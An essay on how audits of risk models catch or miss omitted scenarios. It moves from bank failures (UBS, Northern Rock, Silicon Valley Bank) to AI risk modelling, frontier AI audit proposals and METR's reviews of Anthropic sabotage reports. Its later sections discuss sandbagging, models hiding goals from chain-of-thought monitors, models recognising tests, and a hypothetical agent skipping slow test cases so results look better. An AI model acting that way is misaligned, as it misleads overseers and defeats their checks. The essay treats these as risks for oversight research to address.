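| Bank | Confidence level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 2.5 | 0 | 29 | – |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2.5 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
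| Bank of America | 99% | 2.5 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2.5 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 1 | 4 | – |

The low counts for 2006 should have worried people too. Between 2002 and 2006, seven large firms reported 12 exceptions in total, when accurate models would have produced about 141. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, UBS's exceptions in the third quarter of 2007 were its first since 1998. If exceptions are independent, an accurate 99% model would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going that long without an exception. But the traffic-light rule penalises banks only for having too many exceptions, so a bank did not have to explain to its supervisor why it had none.

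At the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, exceptions (days when losses exceeded value at risk) were rare before June 2007. After that, they occurred on 2.7 to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. But over the whole period, the rate at four of the five was not significantly different from the expected 1%. An auditor who only counted exceptions over the full record would have passed those four, because the quiet years offset the bad ones. All five failed a test for clustering, which simple counts miss. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes this weakness as particularly critical in a crisis, when several consecutive days of unpredicted losses can quickly use up a bank's capital.

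Part of the failure came from stale inputs rather than the structure of the models. O'Brien and Szerszen tried a simple statistical model that used only each bank's past daily profits and gave more weight to recent swings. During the crisis, its exceptions were fewer than those of the banks' own models and didn't cluster. But the model can't show which holdings are causing the risk.

Daily scoring also tests only fairly ordinary losses. To decide how much capital they need to survive a disaster, banks extend the method to much rarer losses. At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank put this figure at €13,611 million, with 99.98% confidence over one year. Losses should exceed that amount about once in 5,000 years, so no record is long enough to test the estimate. Jorion thought the estimate was precise to within several billion euros at best. The insurer AIG maintained until 2007 that it had $15 billion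 more capital than its own model of this kind required, and it later needed a $170 billion government rescue.

### UBS and its top-rated securities

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly because of American mortgages. It explained the causes in a report to its shareholders in April 2008, and its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, confirmed the bank's findings in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

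About half of the write-downs came from "super senior" holdings. A bank can pool mortgage securities in a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and sell claims on the pool in layers. The lower layers take losses first, so the super senior layer at the top loses money only after those below it have been wiped out. UBS sold the lower layers but kept many of the super senior ones, which paid too little interest to attract buyers. By the start of the crisis, it held $50 billion of them.

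These holdings had the highest credit rating, AAA, and UBS made a structural error by modelling them as if they were ordinary AAA company bonds. When a housing market deteriorates, the protective layers can disappear quickly, leaving a holding that seemed almost riskless exposed to losses. The rating had a similar flaw. Jorion explains that the rating agencies had understated how likely different loans were to default together, because they had calibrated their models to years of rising house prices.

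UBS also overestimated the protection from its hedges. Some covered only the first 2 to 4% of losses, yet reports to senior management left out the whole holding, as in the invented bank. Others came from specialist bond insurers, which were more likely to fail if the securities they insured lost value. UBS treated the super senior holdings as adding nothing to value at risk, so key risk reports omitted them. Most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold.

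Risk control staff approved the CDOs one transaction at a time and fairly late in the process. For partially hedged holdings, the approval process began only after UBS had the securities. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that a single review of the whole business might have led to a ceiling. According to Lanka Business Online, UBS's own report blamed its market risk controllers for not "challenging" the CDO traders enough.

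In one case, risk control helped start the problem. Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes a passage from the shareholder report about the bank's emergency reserve of easily sold assets. In 2002, credit risk controllers downgraded Japan, so the reserve's managers had to cut their holdings of Japanese government bonds and began buying American asset-backed securities. UBS later wrote down almost $2 billion on this reserve.

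Internal auditors investigated the investment bank many times before the crisis. They repeatedly warned about its computer systems and approval procedures, but they missed the fault in its risk model, and none of their investigations led to a warning about subprime securities.

The auditors came close to catching the error once. After losses at UBS's internal hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, they told a risk committee that a top-rated CDO layer can deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for an in-depth study of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had followed up the auditors' point about the ratings. The journalist Lukas Haessig writes that risk managers also proposed a rigorous stress test of the American securities, but their report was filed away because of internal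 disagreements.

The Commission found no sign that risk controllers had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it, but its investigation was based partly on UBS's own inquiry. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel prepared the report to the regulator together with internal audit, which had itself missed the danger. Outside lawyers and accountants helped.

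### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, was in danger because of how it borrowed. According to a US diplomatic cable published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, it had expanded aggressively with short-term loans from other banks instead of customers' deposits. Those loans became unavailable in August 2007. The Bank of England had to step in the following month, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

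The UK regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), approved Northern Rock's credit risk models in mid-2007. Such models estimate how many borrowers will fail to repay, and they can be sound without showing whether other banks will keep lending to the bank itself. The approval may therefore have been correct, but anyone who took it as an assessment of the whole bank misunderstood what the FSA had checked.

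The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and the FSA published a summary in March 2008. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) recounts that about eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had put the bank under the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three. Three heads of department were responsible for the bank during the review period, and none met its senior managers. Their division was busy with takeovers and, The CFO also notes, with preparing for new international capital rules.

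The auditors' first criticism is the most relevant to omitted scenarios. According to the cable, stress testing had identified the weakness in Northern Rock's business model, but supervisors did not follow it up sufficiently. *FSA under fire over Northern Rock* reports that the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, told a parliamentary committee that the consequences of the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict, although he admitted a gap in the FSA's stress tests. He may be right, but supervisors did not need to predict the crisis to ask what the bank would do if other banks stopped lending.

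The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, accepted that supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, quotes him as saying it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have affected the outcome. The FSA still promised closer attention to banks' funding and to stress tests, among other changes listed in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*.

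### Were the models wrong, misused or ignored?

Jorion thinks UBS's 29 exceptions in 2007 prove its risk system was flawed. He attributes some firms' model failures that year to weaknesses that specialists already knew about, such as outdated volatility estimates or treating a new security as if it were a familiar one. For 2008, he mainly blames unknown unknowns, including the sudden restrictions on short selling that made many hedges fail.

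Gunter Löffler, whose work Jorion cites, put more of the blame on management. He found that standard statistical models of American house prices would have forecast a range wide enough to include the actual fall. If so, banks could have produced the decisive scenario but didn't. UBS, for example, had left more aggressive assumptions out of its risk simulations because it considered them unrealistic. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested that large banks had not run meaningful stress tests because they expected the government to rescue them.

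Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a bank that acted on backtesting results. According to Jorion, it noticed in December 2006 that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded value at risk for several days in a row. Managers investigated and cut the bank's exposure, and Goldman avoided the worst of the losses in the summer of 2007. The case shows how backtesting can help, but people cite it because Goldman did well, and we don't know how many other banks reacted to similar signals that turned out to be false alarms.

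Jorion also observes that the banks with the most exceptions in their category, UBS and Bear Stearns, had the most devastating losses. His table leaves out Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008 after having only 4 exceptions in 2007, when an accurate model would have produced about 13. *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* explains how a bank with few exceptions can still fail. If a bank doubles all its positions, its losses and its value at risk both double, so the number of exceptions stays the same. *Exceptions to the rule* likewise concludes that exceptions can't be used to predict which banks will fail.

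Each of the three explanations accounts for part of the failure at UBS. The bank modelled the securities wrongly, managers relied on net figures that hid the size of the holdings, and nobody acted on the auditors' remark about ratings. A technical reviewer could have found the modelling error, but somebody would have had to read the committee's minutes and ask what happened next to find that the remark had been ignored.

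### Effective challenge

In April 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Their central demand was for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people should question a model's assumptions and limits, with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get the model changed.

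The part about influence addresses the failure at UBS, where internal auditors understood the weakness of the ratings but nothing changed. It would also have applied to TEPCO's tsunami engineers. But people can be required to challenge a model without knowing which scenario is missing, and nobody seems to have measured whether banks have caught more structural errors since 2011.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists effective independent challenge among its main points. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive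 Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* calls the new guidance the most significant shift in model risk supervision in fifteen years and notes that the guidance excludes generative AI.

The largest change is in enforcement. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still object if they link poor management of model risk to unsafe practices or violations of law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). When a model omits a scenario, that link may be hard to show before the omission causes a loss. But lighter rules could also let a bank's reviewers spend less time on documents and more on the model. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

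Supervisors also began to specify scenarios themselves. By 2009, the Federal Reserve was requiring banks to assess whether they would have enough capital in a severe downturn. The Basel Committee also recommended reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has failed and looks for possible causes. Like fault trees, these tests include only the causes that someone thinks of.

### Silicon Valley Bank

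Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company had $212 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023. It had bought large amounts of long-term bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value, and depositors withdrew their money in a run.

A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth its $100 face value when the market rate is 1.5%. It is worth only about $76 if the market rate rises to 4.5%, because buyers can get a better return elsewhere, and about $110 if the rate falls to 0.5%. A bank holding many such bonds would therefore look stronger in a test that assumed falling rates.

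CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) reports that, apart from 2013 and 2015, almost all the scenarios in the Federal Reserve's tests were recessions with declining inflation and sharply lower short-term rates. The severe scenario for 2022 had rates on US government bonds falling to very low levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. The Federal Reserve began raising its policy rate that year and had raised it by five percentage points by May 2023.

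A rapid rise in interest rates was a known risk. Supervisors had tested rising rates twice, and the ABA Banking Journal (2023) points to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation pushed rates up sharply while unemployment was falling. The omission came from the rules for writing scenarios, so the fault was in the standard, as with the Japanese tsunami method. The ABA Banking Journal explains that the Federal Reserve's framework followed the pattern of postwar American recessions and used unemployment as the main measure of severity. Staff who followed those rules correctly would tend to produce another scenario in which rates fall during a recession.

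Silicon Valley Bank was also outside the regular tests. Bank Director's *Bank Failures Reveal Stress Testing Gaps* (2023) reports that Democratic lawmakers quickly blamed a 2018 decision to relax the testing requirement for mid-sized banks. More frequent testing might have led to closer supervision, but the scenarios used in those years would not have exposed the bank's losses from rising interest rates.

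Supervisors could have seen those losses without a stress test. In Senate testimony, Kupiec (2023) called it "shocking" that examiners had not appreciated what rising rates did to the bonds, because the bank reported their market value every quarter. An auditor could have found the problem by comparing what the bank had paid for its bonds with their current value in those reports.

The Federal Reserve set the scenario for its 2023 stress test before Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks failed. According to Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War*, the scenario again combined a recession with falling interest rates. The results came out in June, after the failures, and large banks passed.

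In 2024, the Federal Reserve added "exploratory" scenarios to cover a wider range of conditions, including higher interest rates. Some other supervisors already varied their tests more. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank run exploratory scenarios every other year, and that the 2024 European test involved a cyberattack.

A stress test must include the right scenario and also model its effects correctly. According to an article reposted by Publicnow (2024), rising rates usually help banks by increasing their interest income. A bank's test result therefore depends partly on whether the model assumes depositors will accept low interest, demand more or leave. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors left within days, but the bank could have passed a test that included the rise in rates if the model assumed they would stay.

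## What auditors are asked to check in AI risk models

Analysts who build risk models for advanced AI have much less history to work from than bank supervisors, who can draw on decades of recessions when they choose scenarios. European rules already call for AI risk models, and researchers have proposed several kinds of audit for AI companies, but specialists don't yet agree on what a good model contains.

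### From a test score to a yearly loss

One of the first detailed examples comes from a team led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how people might use AI in cyberattacks. Each model covers one kind of attacker, one kind of target and one method of attack. In the model they describe most fully, a gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. The calculation has four factors:

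expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team calculates the expected damage first for attackers without useful AI and then for attackers with an AI system of a given ability. Because the calculation multiplies its factors together, if AI raised each of them by half, the expected damage would be five times as high.

The figures for attackers without AI come from news coverage, police and government agencies, security companies and the analysts' own assumptions. The table shows how the analysts estimated the number of gangs.

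| Step | Figure used | Gangs or individuals left |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals working with the eight ransomware groups considered | 3 groups with 150 each, 5 with 50 each | 700 |
| Those that are gangs of about ten people | One third | About 200 |
| Those that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that break in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

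The 29% comes from a security company's figures, but the one third and the first 40% are assumptions. Murray and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40 gangs to reflect the uncertainty. They think each gang most likely makes about 200 attempts a year, which would mean about 2,000 in all.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the modelers break it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker goals, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The attack succeeds only if every included step does, so they multiply together each step's probability of success given that the previous step worked.

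AI enters the model through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The team used Cybench, with 40 exercises from hacking contests, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. For the ransomware model, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task was the hardest an AI system could solve, and to say how each factor would change. The experts answered, discussed their reasons and answered again.

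That took a lot of expert time, so for the other eight models the team had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. One human expert then looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, where the team used both methods, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the AI system did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. So most of the published figures for AI's effect come from an AI system whose estimates may well be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

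Better data would help but are hard to get. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that there are few records of past incidents and no practical way to test AI under nearly real conditions. It adds that analysts struggle to model how the steps of a scenario depend on each other, which is a structural problem.

### What the nine scenarios leave out

A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, gives example lists of attackers, targets and methods that could be combined in 560 ways. The team narrowed these to nine scenarios by favouring attacks that had been common in the past and dropping near-duplicates, combinations that seemed unrealistic, and those where AI would add little.

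These are sensible ways to save effort, but most depend on knowing in advance which attacks will matter. The companion paper accepts that the selection favours historically common scenarios over novel ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads by itself). It defends the choice by arguing that such attacks were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the following twelve months. That may have been right, but that period is now nearly over.

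Other exclusions are choices about scope. The cyber models count only economic damage, so they don't separately estimate deaths from an attack on a power grid. They assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with better defences. They also cover only misuse by people, not AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. The report states all this openly, so an auditor could hardly call these choices errors. But adding up the nine results and calling the sum the total cyber risk from AI would be an error.

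There can also be omissions within a scenario. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a network, which work 20% and 10% of the time. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

Analysts can add a "leak" term to such a formula for routes that nobody has listed. With a 10% leak, the chance becomes

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 35%

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and say they don't claim to have included every route. The leak serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, and its value would be just as hard to choose. An auditor could still ask how the result changes with a leak of 5% or 20%, which would at least make the assumption visible.

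A more serious structural problem affects all the models. An AI system may score too low on a benchmark because the testers didn't get the best out of it, or because it deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). Every estimate based on that score would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would dominate every other parameter in a model that included it. As with the two generators that share a fuel tank, a reviewer who took the nine models one at a time could find each of them reasonable and miss the problem they share.

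The team did test its review process. It gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. For example, it raised the chance that the attackers could run their own code on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one person, he knew that some values might be false, and the published log covers only his comments on those three. The experiment also tested only whether he could spot wrong numbers. It would have been more informative about omissions if the team had removed a step from the attack, or a whole scenario from the list of nine, to see whether he noticed.

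Murray and colleagues also worry that showing experts a finished model shifts their opinions towards it, much as the shortened fault trees did in the experiments with students. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then work towards a consensus. This would be an independent reanalysis, which they note would cost more.

### The European and Californian rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it also have to look for other systemic risks and develop scenarios for the ones they identify. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) says that the Code doesn't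 define this phrase and that there is no consensus on what it means.

Checking that a company has scenarios and a model for each risk is a compliance review. It would expose a company that ignored cyberattacks, because the Code names them. Judging whether the methods are good enough takes a technical peer review, which could compare the company's scenarios with published ones such as SaferAI's. Both kinds of audit can find missing scenarios that somebody has already described. The duty to search might also lead a company to discover new ones, but an auditor who confirms that a search took place may not know what it missed. No part of the process can identify a danger that depends on undiscovered science.

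The Code's commitment 8 requires companies to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk processes, with results going to the board or an equivalent body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes internal auditors for this. Internal auditors can see documents that a company would never give to outsiders, so they are well placed to find a risk that staff know about but have left out of the model. However, UBS's internal auditors warned about top-rated securities, and their warning had no effect. Reporting directly to the board might make such warnings more effective, if the board acts on them.

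California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from AI they use internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

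An audit under this rule would mainly check whether the company kept its commitments, so it could catch an omission only if the company had promised to cover that subject. A company that promises a narrow search can carry it out faithfully and still miss a great deal. But if the framework is published, an outside reader may spot a danger that the company's analysts don't know about, depending on how much detail the company includes.

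The 2026 guidance on model risk for American banks sets no such expectations for generative AI or for agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that even the most mature tradition of model risk management has left these systems out of scope. The guidance therefore provides none of the four kinds of audit for them and can't catch any omissions. Novelty is an odd reason to ask less of a bank's reviewers, because it makes the bank's analysts more likely to miss something, though there is some sense in not applying old rules to a technology they don't fit.

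### Right about one system, wrong about the company

In a more ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) calls for independent experts with deep access to confidential information to verify AI companies' safety claims and judge their practices. The paper warns about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole.

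Suppose an auditor tests a company's public chatbot thoroughly and finds that it refuses every dangerous request. The company's engineers, however, use a stronger, unreleased system with fewer safeguards, which a thief could copy from a poorly protected server. The auditor is right about the chatbot, but a reader who concludes that the company is safe makes an abstraction error. The approval of Northern Rock's credit models encouraged much the same mistake.

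Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use of AI, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. This would fill a gap, since Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance currently extends to company-wide governance. They also note that external checks still largely leave out the risks of using powerful systems internally before release.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. The first represents the best of current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible for AI. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and an audit that thorough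 might have caught the falsified waves at Hamaoka.

In the terms used for other industries, the proposal combines a compliance review with a technical peer review. It is more likely than either alone to find scenarios that someone inside the company knows about, because auditors would interview staff and read governance records. Auditors could also change the scope as issues emerge and choose their own tests, which would allow an adversarial challenge and the discovery of new scenarios. But the proposal's eight design principles don't include building a second risk model, so they don't guarantee an independent reanalysis.

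It sorts risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and emergent social phenomena such as addiction to AI. These categories are broad enough that a new danger would probably fit into one of them. But an auditor could cover all four and still miss the scenario that matters, just as a reactor assessment can include "external hazards" and still underestimate the flood risk from the local river.

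The pace of AI releases also makes auditing difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, and expect tests of a model's behaviour to go out of date faster than reviews of governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to audit findings, so that a finding lapses when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. They also worry that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and recommend a separate body to oversee the auditors. If that body judged auditors mainly by their paperwork, its oversight would become a checkbox exercise too.

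### Rating the search for unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The table compares the median company with an imaginary one that matched the best score on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
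|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't set out how the company would detect a new kind of threat. The raters wanted to see open-ended red teaming, in which people try to make a system do something harmful without a list of harms to test for. This form of adversarial challenge is one of the few requirements aimed directly at scenarios that nobody has described, but it can't find a danger that the system doesn't show during the test.

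The rating is closer to a compliance review. It measures what companies have promised in writing, so a company may search well without saying so, or promise a search and do it badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments exist, not how good they are. Their criteria came from SaferAI, where they all worked and which promotes the kind of risk modelling the criteria reward. They have published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can challenge specific ones.

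The best argument for such ratings is the 54% in the last row, because each of those commitments already appears in some company's framework. That makes it harder for the other companies to call them impractical. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although it is standard in banking.

The scores apply to the frameworks as the raters read them in 2025. Companies revise these documents, and the raters found that some revisions had weakened a commitment without a clear justification. A company's old score is therefore a poor guide to its current framework, which may be better or worse.

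### What researchers still cannot specify

Auditors need a standard to check a company against, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most AI risk standards were written for systems with one narrow purpose. The abilities of a general-purpose system depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it, so its developer can't easily list what it might do. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, but a compliance reviewer could already check whether an organisation keeps such a list.

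Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that traditional risk assessment works where analysts can specify and bound the ways a system may fail, as in nuclear power and aerospace, but that they can't do this for frontier AI. The contrast seems a little too sharp. Nuclear analysts had a long list of failure modes and still missed one, a burst pipe at Kewaunee, for about three decades. Failure modes are probably harder to list for AI, but a reactor auditor shouldn't assume that the list is complete either.

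Open questions about AI risk models include how much of the total risk a set of models covers, how to validate a model, and how to track its assumptions. Without an answer to the first question, an auditor can say that nine scenarios are reasonable but not whether they account for most of the risk or a tenth of it.

They also describe a search method, developed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that goes through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from typical attacks. Analysts trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, and consider what could go wrong through incompetence as well as skill. Like STPA, the method gives people structured prompts for thinking of scenarios, and a technical reviewer or a team of challengers could use it to look for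 ones that haven't been described. Murray and colleagues object that it produces a potentially overwhelming number of scenarios. Somebody would then have to choose among them and could discard an important one.

### Examining the people instead of the documents

All these audits assume that someone at the company understands the work under review. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that this will remain true as AI does more of the research. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its AI, Claude, was leading 26% of its research and development work, where "leading" means that Claude completes most of a task and a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

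Comprehension audits were proposed in October 2026. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. No single person needs to know everything, as long as somebody in the group understands each important part.

The required level of understanding varies with the subject. The group must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and know the findings well. It doesn't have to explain the root causes of an AI model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. If the group fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The researchers can appeal.

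This audit is closest to a technical peer review that tests the researchers' understanding. It could catch omissions that are visible in the work but that nobody has read closely enough to notice. Suppose an AI agent runs a safety test and skips all the cases that take too long. The researchers see a good result and approve it. An auditor who asks how the agent chose the cases would soon find that nobody knows. The audit can't reveal a mechanism still unknown to science, and the lower standard for explaining model behaviour sensibly allows for that.

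The incentive an audit creates might matter as much as the examination itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less likely to rely on automation uncritically. But in the forecasting tournament, people who had to answer for their method were less accurate than those judged on results. Researchers might similarly learn to give fluent explanations of whatever auditors usually ask about.

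People can also understand their own work without noticing what it leaves out. TEPCO's engineers could easily have passed a comprehension audit on their tsunami calculations, and the managers who set the result aside might have passed too.

Comprehension audits are still only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes understanding a condition for continuing work. The same kind of audit would also suit people who build risk models, especially now that AI systems supply some of the estimates. An auditor could pick one of the hundreds of combinations a team discarded and ask who decided to drop it and on what evidence.

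## What outside reviews of AI risk reports have found

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published three detailed reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Two of the reports were about sabotage, in which an AI system acts on its own and contributes to a later catastrophe. The third was about AI that takes over research and development (R&D). METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time but disputed much of the reasoning and thought the evidence in the R&D report was inadequate.

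Those conclusions are in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Reviewers can agree with such a phrase more easily than with a figure, because two people who both call a risk very low may have estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Access and time

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) draws on the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and samples from earlier safety tests. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had interviewed only one before publishing.

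The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), took about a third as long. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also received the questions from a staff survey and summaries of follow-up conversations.

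| Subject of the risk report | Review period | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 26 October 2025 | 6, later 3 | 17, later 9 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 8, later 6 | 15, later 9 |
| Automated R&D | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | 5, later 4 | 4, later 3 |

A significant issue is one that makes a claim meaningfully more uncertain without overturning the report's conclusion. The counts fell mainly because Anthropic revised its reports. The lower counts for the R&D report depend on two corrections that the reviewers expected Anthropic to make.

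One correction in the pilot review came after METR asked Anthropic for more information about a checklist answer. Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down a harmful plan may learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning, and people who monitor that reasoning would then miss it. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of the report. The information was available inside the company, but the people who filled in the checklist had apparently not looked hard enough.

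All three were technical peer reviews, in which METR started from Anthropic's argument and list of dangers. The reviewers could not directly verify everything they received, including estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. They would have had trouble detecting a false record like the one at Hamaoka.

OpenAI commissioned a narrower review in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. Because anyone can download and retrain these models, OpenAI retrained one to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. According to OpenAI, repeating the work would have taken a lot of resources, so it asked outsiders to assess its methods and results over several weeks. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 9 and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier OpenAI model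 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a mistake in this one could have changed the verdict.

### Where the faults were

METR sorts the issues it raises into problems with the reasoning and problems with the information provided. The table sorts the significant ones by the four places where an estimate can fail. It covers the 3 in the published pilot review and the 8 and 5 in the original versions of the other two reviews. It counts tests and surveys as inputs because AI risk reports rely heavily on them.

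| Place of failure | Issues | What the reviewers objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 | Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one |
| Inputs | 8 | Models may recognise tests (raised in both sabotage reviews); known misbehaviour suggests that the tests miss more; the evidence that the model cannot hide its goals is weak; nobody directly measured its ability to reason in hidden ways; Anthropic did not explain how hard some kinds of sabotage would be; the survey's answer options were too coarse; staff may misjudge what AI can do |
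| Model structure | 6 | A model might hide its goals without reasoning about them in writing; harmful goals might arise in other stages of training; the report did not specify which abilities sabotage requires; three pathways depend on the same assessment; Anthropic did not show that AI research is a good guide to other fields; AI might greatly speed up research without fully automating it |
| Framing | 1 | The conclusions should apply only while no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale |

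Some of these could go in a different row. The objection about other fields of research, for instance, is partly about framing. But inputs would remain the largest group.

Models often recognise safety tests, so good behaviour in a test may be poor evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, even if an auditor accepts the test as sound.

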